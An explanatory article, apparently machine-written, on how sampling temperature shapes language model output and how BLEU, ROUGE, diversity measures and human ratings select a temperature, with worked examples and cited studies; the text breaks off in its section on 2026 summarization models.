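# Choosing a Language Model's Sampling Temperature: Automatic Metrics and Human Preference

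## What is sampling temperature, and how do BLEU and human raters score its output?

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into the text a language model produces. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. At a low temperature it nearly always writes the most likely continuation, and raising the temperature makes it choose unlikely ones more often. Developers and researchers usually choose a temperature by generating text at several settings, scoring each batch and keeping the setting that scored best. The scores may come from people who judge the output or from a formula that compares it with reference texts. BLEU is the best-known formula of this kind.

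### From scores to words

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it.

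Temperature enters at the softmax step. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, give the standard form:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the scores by T before taking the exponential stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

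| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) At T = 1, sampling uses the probabilities the model learned in training. Halving the temperature moves most of B's and C's share to A, and doubling it makes the probabilities more even. The odds of A against B are exp(1/T), or about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so A is always the most likely.

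An equivalent method starts from the probabilities. Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, divide the logarithm of each probability by T, which amounts to raising the probability to the power 1/T, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Squaring 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and rescaling gives the T = 0.5 row of the table.

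These shifts are modest for one token but compound over many. If the same three scores came up twenty times in a row, the chance of drawing A every time would be about 1 in 3,500 at T = 1 and about 1 in 17 at T = 0.5. A paragraph has a hundred tokens or more, so changing T by a few tenths can alter its whole character.

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely next token approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, which always picks that token, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time. The formula divides by T and is undefined at zero, so a reported "T = 0" means greedy decoding.

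Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, is a separate control often used with temperature. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it to exclude improbable tokens. The software keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and T = 1 in the example, A and B together reach 0.91, so C drops out. If the software first applies T = 2, A and B reach only 0.81, so C stays in. Because the two settings interact, anyone studying temperature has to hold p fixed. Setting p = 1 disables nucleus sampling.

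### How BLEU scores an output

Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It compares an output with a reference, which is a human-written or otherwise approved text for the same input. For each length n, BLEU divides the number of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference by the total number of n-grams in the output. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit called clipping. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated six times would get a perfect single-word score against almost any English reference.

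With mₙ for the clipped share at length n, BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares up to some maximum length N, times a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × exp( (1/N) × Σₙ log mₙ )

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a very short output could score well by containing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

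This example computes BLEU using only one-word and two-word sequences, with "the river will flood the town tonight" as the reference and "the flood will reach the town" as the output. Of the output's six words, all but "reach" occur in the reference, so m₁ = 5/6. Of its five two-word sequences, only "the town" occurs in the reference, so m₂ = 1/5. The geometric mean of m₁ and m₂ is √(5/6 × 1/5) ≈ 0.41. The output is one word shorter than the seven-word reference, so the penalty is exp(1 − 7/6) ≈ 0.85. The BLEU score is 0.41 × 0.85 ≈ 0.35.

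"The town will flood the river tonight" scores 0.82 against the same reference, because all seven words and four of the six two-word sequences match, and no penalty applies. BLEU ranks this output above the previous one, but most readers would reverse the order. BLEU rewards shared wording, which is only loosely tied to meaning in a single sentence.

In practice N is usually 4. The first output above would then score zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To make zero scores less likely, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before they divide, and scoring software replaces zero counts with small positive values.

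The brevity penalty can lower a BLEU score considerably. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on writing emergency warnings in five languages. Before any extra training, and with a bare prompt at T = 0.2, the model's warnings averaged 173 characters, compared with 304 for the references. The penalty cut the model's BLEU score by about half, from 0.114 to 0.056.

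BLEU also needs a reference text to compare with, and a task such as continuing a news story has no single right answer. Nadeem and colleagues therefore scored each generated sentence against a pool of 10,000 real sentences and averaged the results. This average measures whether the phrasing resembles that of news text in general, which makes it a different quantity from the BLEU score of a translation against its own reference.

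ROUGE (Lin, 2004), the usual metric for summaries, divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference. It therefore measures how much of the reference the output covers (recall), whereas BLEU measures how much of the output matches the reference (precision). The flood example has a ROUGE score of 5/7 for single words and 1/6 for pairs. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the flood example, that series has four words ("the … will … the town"). Researchers often report ROUGE-L as a balance of precision and recall, which here is 8/13, or 0.62.

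Such scores depend on details of the software. Gonella and colleagues noticed that a standard ROUGE program discards every character except Latin letters and digits, leaving only about 2% of the Bulgarian reference tokens and 5% of the Greek. They replaced that component; otherwise, their Greek and Bulgarian scores would have measured agreement on numerals and foreign names.

### Why anyone uses a formula

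Researchers use automatic metrics because human evaluation takes so long. Lin noted that a simple human evaluation on the scale of one annual summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours of work. A program computes BLEU for thousands of outputs in seconds and gives the same answer every time, which makes it practical to try a dozen settings in an afternoon. BLEU and ROUGE are proxy metrics, automatic scores that stand in for human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called ROUGE a rough proxy for the summary quality they cared about.

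Researchers still rely on automatic metrics such as BLEU despite much criticism. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, and BLEU appeared in more than four out of five papers on machine translation. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the period, while the use of language models to rate output rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Yang and colleagues also checked 183 mentions of metrics by hand and found that at most 36% included a statement of what property of the text the metric was supposed to measure. A paper that uses BLEU to choose a temperature will therefore often not say what BLEU is meant to measure.

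### What raters do

Human evaluation mostly takes one of two forms. In rating, a person reads one output alone and scores it, commonly from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), as *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) describes for summaries. In pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Rating has been more popular. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used rating scales.

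Rating has known weaknesses. Raters have to keep the same standard from the first output to the last, and one may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has established. Choosing between two outputs only requires comparing them, and *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that people find it easier for this reason. However, a choice doesn't show how large the gap is or whether either output was any good. Some studies present three or more outputs at once and ask for the best, or for the best and the worst.

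Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose between two summaries of each Reddit post. In a separate exercise, the raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the important information the summary includes), accuracy (whether the post supports its statements), coherence (how easily it reads on its own) and overall quality. Even careful raters can still prefer different summaries. The hired raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

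Researchers ask human raters different questions depending on the task. Yang and colleagues found that dialogue researchers tend to ask about coherence, appropriateness and how engaging a reply is, while summarization researchers increasingly ask about factual truth and omissions. The wording matters particularly when comparing temperatures. Nadeem and colleagues asked crowdworkers how likely a sentence was to appear in a news article, on a scale from 0 ("Invalid") to 5 ("Very Expected"). This is a sensible test of whether machine-written news passes for news, but it also gives the top mark to the most expected sentence, and lower temperatures produce more expected sentences almost by definition. Raters asked which story is more interesting might well rank the same outputs differently.

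### Quality and diversity

The discussion so far concerns quality, or how good individual outputs are, which researchers usually measure by the average human rating. Temperature also changes diversity, or how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. A rater who reads one output, or two outputs from different settings, cannot tell whether the model would have written nearly the same thing on the next ten attempts. Nadeem and colleagues believed that people cannot easily estimate diversity, and measured it by formula even in their human evaluation.

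One such measure is entropy, the average unpredictability of a random draw:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. In the three-token example it is 0.64 bits at T = 0.5, 1.20 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 2. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58, when all are equally likely, and greedy decoding gives 0. The same formula works on finished text if pᵢ is each n-gram's share of all n-grams in a large batch of outputs. A batch in which the same phrases keep recurring has low n-gram entropy.

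Self-BLEU is the other common measure. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring each generated text by BLEU, with the rest of the batch as its references, and averaging the scores. A higher self-BLEU means the outputs are more alike, and so less diverse. The references must exclude the text being scored, which would otherwise match itself perfectly. The formula in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) makes this exclusion explicit.

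The results in *Texygen* show why BLEU alone is not enough. Zhu and colleagues compared six text generators on image captions, counting sequences of up to five words. LeakGAN had the highest BLEU score against real captions it had not trained on, 0.230, but it also had the highest self-BLEU, 0.780, so its captions were the least varied by that measure. An ordinary language model scored 0.189 on BLEU and 0.408 on self-BLEU.

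### Two sweeps

A temperature sweep means generating outputs at several temperatures and scoring each set. The example below uses BLEU as the criterion and the settings from *CrisiLangs*.

1. Fix everything except the temperature, including the model, the prompts and the nucleus threshold. Gonella and colleagues set p to 1 and capped each warning at 128 tokens.
2. Choose the temperatures. They took 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.
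3. Generate outputs for the same prompts at every temperature. They had 100 test events in each of five languages and drew one warning per event and temperature, which makes 2,500 warnings for each version of the model.
4. Compute BLEU for each temperature's outputs against the references.
5. Keep the temperature with the highest score.

Sampling one output per prompt takes little computation but gives noisy scores. At T = 0.2 a second output would look much like the first, while at T = 1 it could differ a lot, so a small gap between two temperatures may be due to chance. Sampling several outputs per prompt would help, and with an automatic metric this requires little beyond extra computing time.

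When human raters are the criterion, the first three steps stay the same. The researcher then shuffles the outputs and gives them to raters without showing the temperatures. In a rating design, the temperature with the highest average rating wins. Nadeem and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 200 outputs per setting, which gave 5,000 ratings for each setting. In a pairwise design, raters choose between outputs from two temperatures, and the temperature whose outputs they choose most often wins. Five temperatures make ten pairs for each prompt, so judging every pair once for 100 prompts takes 1,000 comparisons.

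Human rating is expensive, so Gonella and colleagues first used automatic scores to narrow the field, and showed raters only the three best-scoring temperatures, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One native speaker per language, with expertise in crisis communication, saw all three warnings for an event side by side and picked the one that was most natural, grammatical and faithful to the task, or left the item blank if none was acceptable. The raters covered 50 events per language for each of two versions of the trained model, making at most 500 choices in all. This design is reasonable for a team that needs a usable setting, but the raters could not have chosen 0.8 or 1.0, because the researchers had already excluded those temperatures based on the automatic scores.

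The BLEU sweep and the human sweep start from the same outputs and each produce one temperature, but the two temperatures can differ. The best temperature by BLEU is the one whose outputs are worded most like the references. The best temperature by human rating depends on what the raters like and what the researchers asked them. Sometimes the two temperatures are the same, in well-documented cases, and sometimes they are far enough apart to change which model looks better.

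## What does choosing a temperature by maximising a score select for?

A sweep selects the temperature with the highest average score. Averaging does not reward variety, whether the scores come from BLEU or from people, so this method favours the single highest-scoring output for each prompt. Adjusting the temperature cannot reliably produce that output, which is the main reason a sweep can select a temperature above zero.

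### An average gives no credit for variety

Fix a prompt, and write s(y) for the score of an output y and q(y) for the probability that the model produces y at the chosen settings. The expected score is

S(q) = Σ q(y) s(y), summed over all possible outputs y

Each probability enters this sum once, multiplied by a fixed number, so S is linear in q. A weighted average of scores can't exceed the highest score, so always producing the top-scoring output scores at least as high as any mixture. Suppose three translations of a sentence score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45. A model that produces each of them a third of the time averages about 0.48, and a model that always produces the first averages 0.50. If two outputs tie for the top score, any mixture of the two gets that same score.

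Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same argument about training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its expected reward. If the objective includes nothing else, the optimal model puts all its probability on the one sequence with the highest reward, so it would write the same text every time even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

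The argument also applies to human evaluation. An average rating from 1 to 5 is linear in q, just as an average BLEU score is, and so is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. None of these measures rewards diversity, so if a BLEU sweep and a human sweep lead to different temperatures, it is because BLEU and human raters score different outputs highly.

This loss matters little for some tasks. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. But they add that the spread of a model's probabilities carries information about its uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor.

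### Why a sweep can stop above zero

Someone free to choose any distribution q would maximise the score by putting all the probability on the best-scoring output. A temperature sweep offers much less freedom. Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the model's most probable output, which may not be the one with the best score.

A hypothetical prompt has three possible outputs. A has probability 0.5 and scores 0.3, B has probability 0.4 and scores 0.5, and C has probability 0.1 and scores 0.

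| Temperature | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| T = 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Always producing B would score 0.50, but no temperature can achieve this because temperature never changes how the outputs rank by probability. Cooling from T = 1 raises the score at first by making the worthless C less likely, but further cooling lowers it by making B less likely. The score peaks near T = 0.45.

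Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the general rule. Let α = 1/T, so that cooling raises α and the tempered probabilities are proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the model's own distribution at T = 1. Differentiating gives dq/dα = q × (log p − the average of log p), and therefore

dS/dα = Cov(s, log p)

with the covariance taken over the outputs at the current temperature. Cooling raises the average score as long as the more probable of those outputs tend to score higher, and lowers it once they tend to score lower. In the example C keeps the covariance positive at T = 1. Below about 0.45 hardly anything except A and B remains, and the more probable of the two scores worse.

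Favouring more probable outputs can raise the score over a wide range of temperatures. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 50.8% at T = 1 and 68.3% at T = 0.25. They also constructed scores whose correlation with log-probability ranged from positive to negative, and found that the gain from sharpening the distribution grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between score and log-probability.

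A real sweep also averages over many prompts, and on each one greedy decoding (T = 0) either always succeeds or always fails. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success rates on individual questions changed with temperature, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They tested four open models on coding, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe. On questions a model solved at T = 0, its success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, its success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell. Some of those peaks came at temperatures barely above zero, where a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong greedy answer.

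A single temperature for a whole test set is therefore a compromise between these two groups of questions. If a sweep selects T = 0.6, the extra successes on one group outweighed the losses on the other, which is not evidence that the metric rewards variety.

### Putting a price on diversity

For variety to count, the objective needs a term for it. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, proposed maximising

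G(q) = Q(q) + λ H(q)

Here Q is the average human judgement of the outputs, H is their entropy, a measure of diversity, and λ is the amount of average quality one would give up for one more unit of entropy. For translation λ might be close to zero. For conversation it should be higher, since a reasonable reply such as "I don't know" becomes terrible when repeated on every turn.

Nobody can collect human judgements of every possible text, so suppose that log p(y) stands in for quality. The problem is then to choose q to maximise

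Σ q(y) log p(y) − λ Σ q(y) log q(y)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Give that constraint a multiplier η and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

log p(y) − λ log q(y) − λ − η = 0

Solving for q(y), and using the constraint to fix the constant, gives

q(y) = p(y)^(1/λ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/λ)

For λ above zero the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. It is also the power form of the temperature formula, with T = λ. When λ is 0, the model should always produce its most probable output. When λ is 1, it should sample from its own distribution unchanged, and when λ is higher, from a flatter one.

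The three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 provide a check. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the objective is −0.41 for greedy decoding, −0.42 for sampling at T = 1, and −0.34 for sampling at T = 0.5, which is the best possible value. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a single next token, using the model's raw scores in place of log p. The raw scores differ from log p only by a constant, which cancels. Without the entropy term, the paper's objective reduces to greedy decoding.

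Of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is also the closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace a version of this theorem to 1978. It requires the original distribution to have a single most probable outcome.

A temperature can express a weight λ on variety, but a sweep that maximises the average score gives variety no weight (λ = 0). The T it returns depends on how the scores relate to the model's probabilities. The derivation also treats log p as the measure of quality, and human ratings follow log p only up to a point. For a different score s, the best distribution is proportional to exp(s/λ), which tempering can produce only if s increases linearly with log p.

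The objective can also penalise departure from the original model. In the training method that Korbak and colleagues analyse, the objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimum is proportional to p(y) exp(s(y)/β), so every text the original model could write keeps some probability. Tomihari and Sato use log p as the reward and get a distribution proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which is equivalent to a temperature of β/(1 + β). This temperature is always below 1. For example, β = 1/3 gives T = 0.25.

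### Whole texts and single tokens

The derivation applies to any finite set of outcomes, including the set of all texts up to some length. Applying temperature to whole texts is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and the denominator sums over all of them. Software instead applies the temperature to the next-token probabilities and rescales them at every step.

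The two procedures give different distributions. With Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the sums that rescale each step, a text of L tokens has these probabilities:

- whole-text temperature: p(y)^(1/T) / Z
- token-by-token temperature: p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L)

Z is the same for every text, but each step's sum depends on the words so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the two distributions agree only if the product of the step sums is the same for every text.

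Zhang and colleagues give a small counterexample. A model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The two texts that begin with A have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that begin with B have 0.25 each. At a whole-text temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities, the chance of starting with A is

(0.1² + 0.4²) / (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5763

and the chance of starting with B is 0.4237. Token-by-token temperature leaves A and B at 0.5 each, since equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Using a different temperature at each step wouldn't help.

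A gains because it leads to the single most probable text. Tomihari and Sato show that, in general, when two tokens have similar probability, whole-text temperature gives more weight to the one whose continuations are more concentrated. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which a first token has probability 0.4 and two equally likely continuations. At T = 0.5, its probability falls to 0.308 when the temperature applies token by token, and to 0.213 when it applies to whole texts.

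The gap persists at T = 0, where whole-text cooling gives the most probable text and token-by-token cooling gives the greedy one. Suppose the first token is B with probability 0.55 or A with probability 0.45. B is followed by either of two equally likely tokens, while A is followed by one particular token with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with B and produces a text with probability 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, but the most probable text starts with A and has probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405.

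Raising the temperature can even reduce diversity when it is applied token by token. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model of two-token texts in which the first choice is almost even, 0.51 against 0.49. The likelier first token leads to another nearly even choice, and the less likely one leads to a nearly certain choice. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first choice more even, so more texts start with the less likely token and have a predictable second token. The entropy of the whole text falls from 1.55 bits to 1.52 before it starts to rise again. The effect is small, and they leave open whether real language models behave this way.

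The evidence on whether whole-text or token-by-token sampling works better is mixed. Tomihari and Sato found that an approximation to whole-text sampling raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 68.3% to 71.4% at the same exponent. But human raters judged Zhang and colleagues' whole-text sampler worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. Either way, the identity T = λ is exact for one token and only approximate for a text.

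### The brevity penalty can reward length

If temperature changes the length of the outputs, it changes their BLEU score through the brevity penalty as well as through the wording.

In an invented example, the references have 10 words. Greedy outputs have 8 words and a precision of 0.40 (the geometric mean of the n-gram shares). The penalty for short outputs is exp(1 − 10/8) ≈ 0.78, so they score 0.31. At T = 0.6, the outputs have 10 words and incur no penalty, so they score 0.35, which is their precision. The sweep therefore selects T = 0.6, even though the greedy outputs have higher precision. If the greedy outputs had 9 words at the same precision, they would score 0.36 and the sweep would select them. The 8-word outputs score lower only because they are too short. A minimum length would fix that directly, without the randomness that a higher temperature adds.

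The penalty halved BLEU for the untrained model in the emergency-warning study by Gonella and colleagues, and a factor of that size would outweigh most differences in wording between neighbouring temperatures. The effect can also work in the opposite direction. A high temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, including the one that ends the text, so outputs may stop early and score lower as a result.

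BLEU scores that pool counts over a whole test set aren't exact averages of the scores for individual outputs. Long outputs can make up for short ones in the total length, which avoids the brevity penalty even if the short ones alone would incur it. Pooling still doesn't reward varied outputs to the same prompt, because a model can get roughly the same balance with one fixed output per prompt, long for some prompts and short for others.

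### Scoring against a whole corpus

When BLEU compares every output with one large pool of real text, as in the study by Nadeem and colleagues, a model can score well without responding to anything in particular. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) points out that a model that repeats one good sentence forever gets a perfect BLEU score. This can happen at low temperatures. When a model writes news sentences without a prompt, greedy decoding produces the same sentence every time, which in that paper's samples is a stock-market report.

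Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, work out the simplest case, in which every text is one word. If word i has probability pᵢ in real text and qᵢ in the model's output, the expected BLEU score against R randomly drawn references is

Σ qᵢ × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^R]

This score is also linear in q. Suppose real texts are "yes" half the time, "no" 30% of the time and "maybe" 20% of the time, and there are five references. "Yes" then matches at least one reference with probability 0.97, "no" with 0.83 and "maybe" with 0.67. A model that reproduces the real proportions exactly scores 0.87, while a model that always writes "yes" scores 0.97. Corpus BLEU therefore favours low temperatures whenever the greedy text is made of common phrases.

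Reporting self-BLEU alongside BLEU reveals the repetition, but the two scores can still be gamed. Li and colleagues mixed sentences copied from the reference set, which raised BLEU, with strings of random tokens, which lowered self-BLEU. Both scores used sequences of up to four words. At the same self-BLEU as real text, the mixture scored 0.16 higher on BLEU than real image captions and 0.21 higher than real news.

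Their alternative includes a term that isn't linear. With p and q now standing for the shares of each short word sequence in real and generated text, it amounts to maximising

2 Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ qᵢ² = Σ pᵢ² − Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The first sum rewards sequences that are common in real text, and the second penalises repetition. The right-hand side is largest when q equals p, so the best model matches real text, including its variety. When Li and colleagues varied the temperature of a small language model, the mismatch was smallest near T = 1.

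### Keeping only the best of several outputs

Best-of-k scoring draws k outputs for each prompt and counts only the best one. Suppose greedy decoding produces an acceptable match on 30% of prompts. Ten greedy outputs for a prompt are ten copies, so the best-of-ten score is still 30%. Suppose sampling has a 15% chance of a match on every prompt. The chance of at least one match in k independent draws is

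1 − (1 − 0.15)^k

which is 15% for one draw, 28% for two, 39% for three and about 80% for ten. Greedy decoding wins on the average score by two to one, and sampling wins from the third draw onwards. The outputs are the same in both cases, and only the rule for scoring them has changed.

The result depends on how the 15% success rate is spread across prompts. If sampling succeeded half the time on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest, its average would still be 15%, but ten draws would raise it only to about 30%. Randomness helps here because it gives the model a chance on prompts where the greedy output fails, and best-of-k scoring ignores the failed draws when another succeeds. The rule doesn't reward variety itself, so if a model could already produce the best output for each prompt, repeating that output would be optimal.

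Tu, Ding and colleagues (2019) reported both average and best scores in *Generating Diverse Story Continuations with Controllable Semantics*. Their models wrote the last sentence of a five-sentence story, and the researchers used BLEU (here on a scale of 0 to 100, with one-word and two-word sequences) to compare it with the original ending. They compared sampling with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete ones.

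| Outputs per story | Method | Average BLEU | Best BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beam search | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| 3 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | 16.3 | 20.3 |
| 3 | Sampling, T = 0.6 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| 30 | Beam search | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| 30 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | Beam search | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| 100 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | 16.3 | 32.1 |

With three outputs, beam search has a higher average score than sampling at T = 0.5 but a lower best score. Drawing more samples leaves the sampling average unchanged, as expected, but raises the best score from 20.3 to 32.1. More randomness isn't always better, since sampling at T = 0.6 with three outputs scores lower than beam search on both measures.

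Crowdworkers then chose which set of three suggestions would be more helpful for writing the next line. They picked beam search 43 times and sampling 16 times, and found neither helpful 29 times. Tu and colleagues ran this test at T = 0.6, where beam search also had the higher BLEU score. They did not test T = 0.5, where one method had the higher average score and the other had the higher best score.

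The right temperature therefore depends on k, the number of attempts. Orly and colleagues compared fixed temperatures with the best possible mixture of temperatures for each k. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% behind the mixture for some values of k. Choosing a single temperature for each k recovered much of that loss. A temperature tuned on one output per prompt may therefore be a poor choice for a system that samples twenty.

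Best-of-k scoring also assumes that something can pick out the best output. Unit tests can do this for code, and a writer can do it for three suggested sentences. A best BLEU score relies on a reference text, which a deployed system doesn't have. Some systems instead take a majority vote among the answers, which responds to temperature differently. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sharpened whole-text distributions with an exponent of 4, the counterpart of T = 0.25, before taking votes among eight answers. Scores fell in seven of nine model-test combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Sharpening could raise the total probability of correct answers and still hurt the vote, because the most likely wrong answer gained even more. Best-of-k scoring would miss this because it depends only on the chance that a single draw is correct.

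## Which temperatures do people prefer?

When people judge one model's outputs at several temperatures, they usually prefer a setting below 1, but how far below depends on the model and the task. In one comparison of book summaries, the best setting was about 0.6 for a smaller model and 0.3 for a larger one. In a 2026 test, raters barely distinguished summaries generated at 0 from those generated at 0.7. But when older models wrote stories at temperature zero (greedy decoding), nearly all the stories ended in a loop of repeated phrases, and raters almost always ranked them below sampled ones.

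### Book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Software cuts a book into passages, and the model summarises each passage, then summarises the summaries until only one is left. The paper compared temperatures on the first step, in which the model summarises a passage in at most 128 tokens. It tested two models, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), that had learned to summarise only by imitating summaries people wrote.

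The raters were trained, paid by the hour and fluent in English, and many had already judged Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. They scored summaries from 1 to 7, mainly on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Their instructions asked them to judge how well each summary used its length, whether that was 100 tokens or 200. This is a sensible precaution in a temperature study, because temperature can change output length and raters may favour longer summaries for the extra information.

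Ratings peaked at around T = 0.6 for the smaller model and around T = 0.3 for the larger one. Summaries of summaries followed a similar pattern, though the estimates were noisier. Wu and colleagues later found that temperatures that did well on the separate steps also tended to produce better summaries of the full book.

Neither model did best at temperature zero, and their best temperatures differed by a factor of two even though the task and instructions were the same. As the temperature fell and the summaries became more probable, the larger model's ratings apparently kept improving past the point where the smaller model's peaked. Perhaps a stronger model's most probable text is better, but two models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

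The same team used a much higher temperature, typically T = 1, to sample pairs of summaries for further training. Raters chose between two summaries of the same passage, which would have been difficult if the summaries were nearly identical.

### Replies to film dialogue

An older experiment shows that the preference also depends on what the raters judge. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, trained a model on film subtitles to produce the next line of a conversation. They gave it 100 lines of film dialogue and generated ten replies to each line with each decoding method. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each reply on three questions: whether it was fluent, whether it was an adequate response and whether it was interesting. Three workers judged each reply, for a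 total of 3,000 judgements per method.

The workers rated replies at T = 1.0 lower than replies at T = 0.5 on all three questions. The table gives the share of positive answers for T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, with some other methods for comparison.

| Source of the reply | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 79.5% | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Beam search | 95.0% | 62.1% | 33.6% |
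| T = 0.7 | 75.8% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| T = 1.0, ten most probable tokens only | 74.5% | 41.8% | 38.7% |
| T = 1.0 | 55.0% | 30.3% | 38.6% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered fluency by about 21 percentage points and adequacy by about ten, but interest stayed the same. A study that measured only interest would have found no difference between the two temperatures. Beam search, which doesn't sample, scored higher on fluency than even the human replies but had the lowest interest score in the table.

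The replies make the ratings easy to understand. For the film line "Look, nobody knows we did it," the model's answers at T = 0.5 included "What's the matter with you?", which is bland but possible. At T = 1.0 they included "We didn't have a plan I engineered a policy."

Sampling only from the ten most probable tokens restored nearly all of the lost fluency without lowering the temperature. But it also reduced the variety of word pairs to the same level as sampling at T = 0.7.

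Ippolito and colleagues expected more diverse sets of replies to seem more interesting, but they found no such link across their methods. They concluded that the usual diversity scores don't capture what people mean by interesting. Their model was an LSTM, a type of network no longer used for this purpose, and a current model makes far fewer mistakes of this sort at T = 1.

### Summaries by 2026 models

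With recent models, the effect of temperature can shrink to almost nothing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. They used greedy decoding for the main comparison, then checked whether that choice had affected the result.

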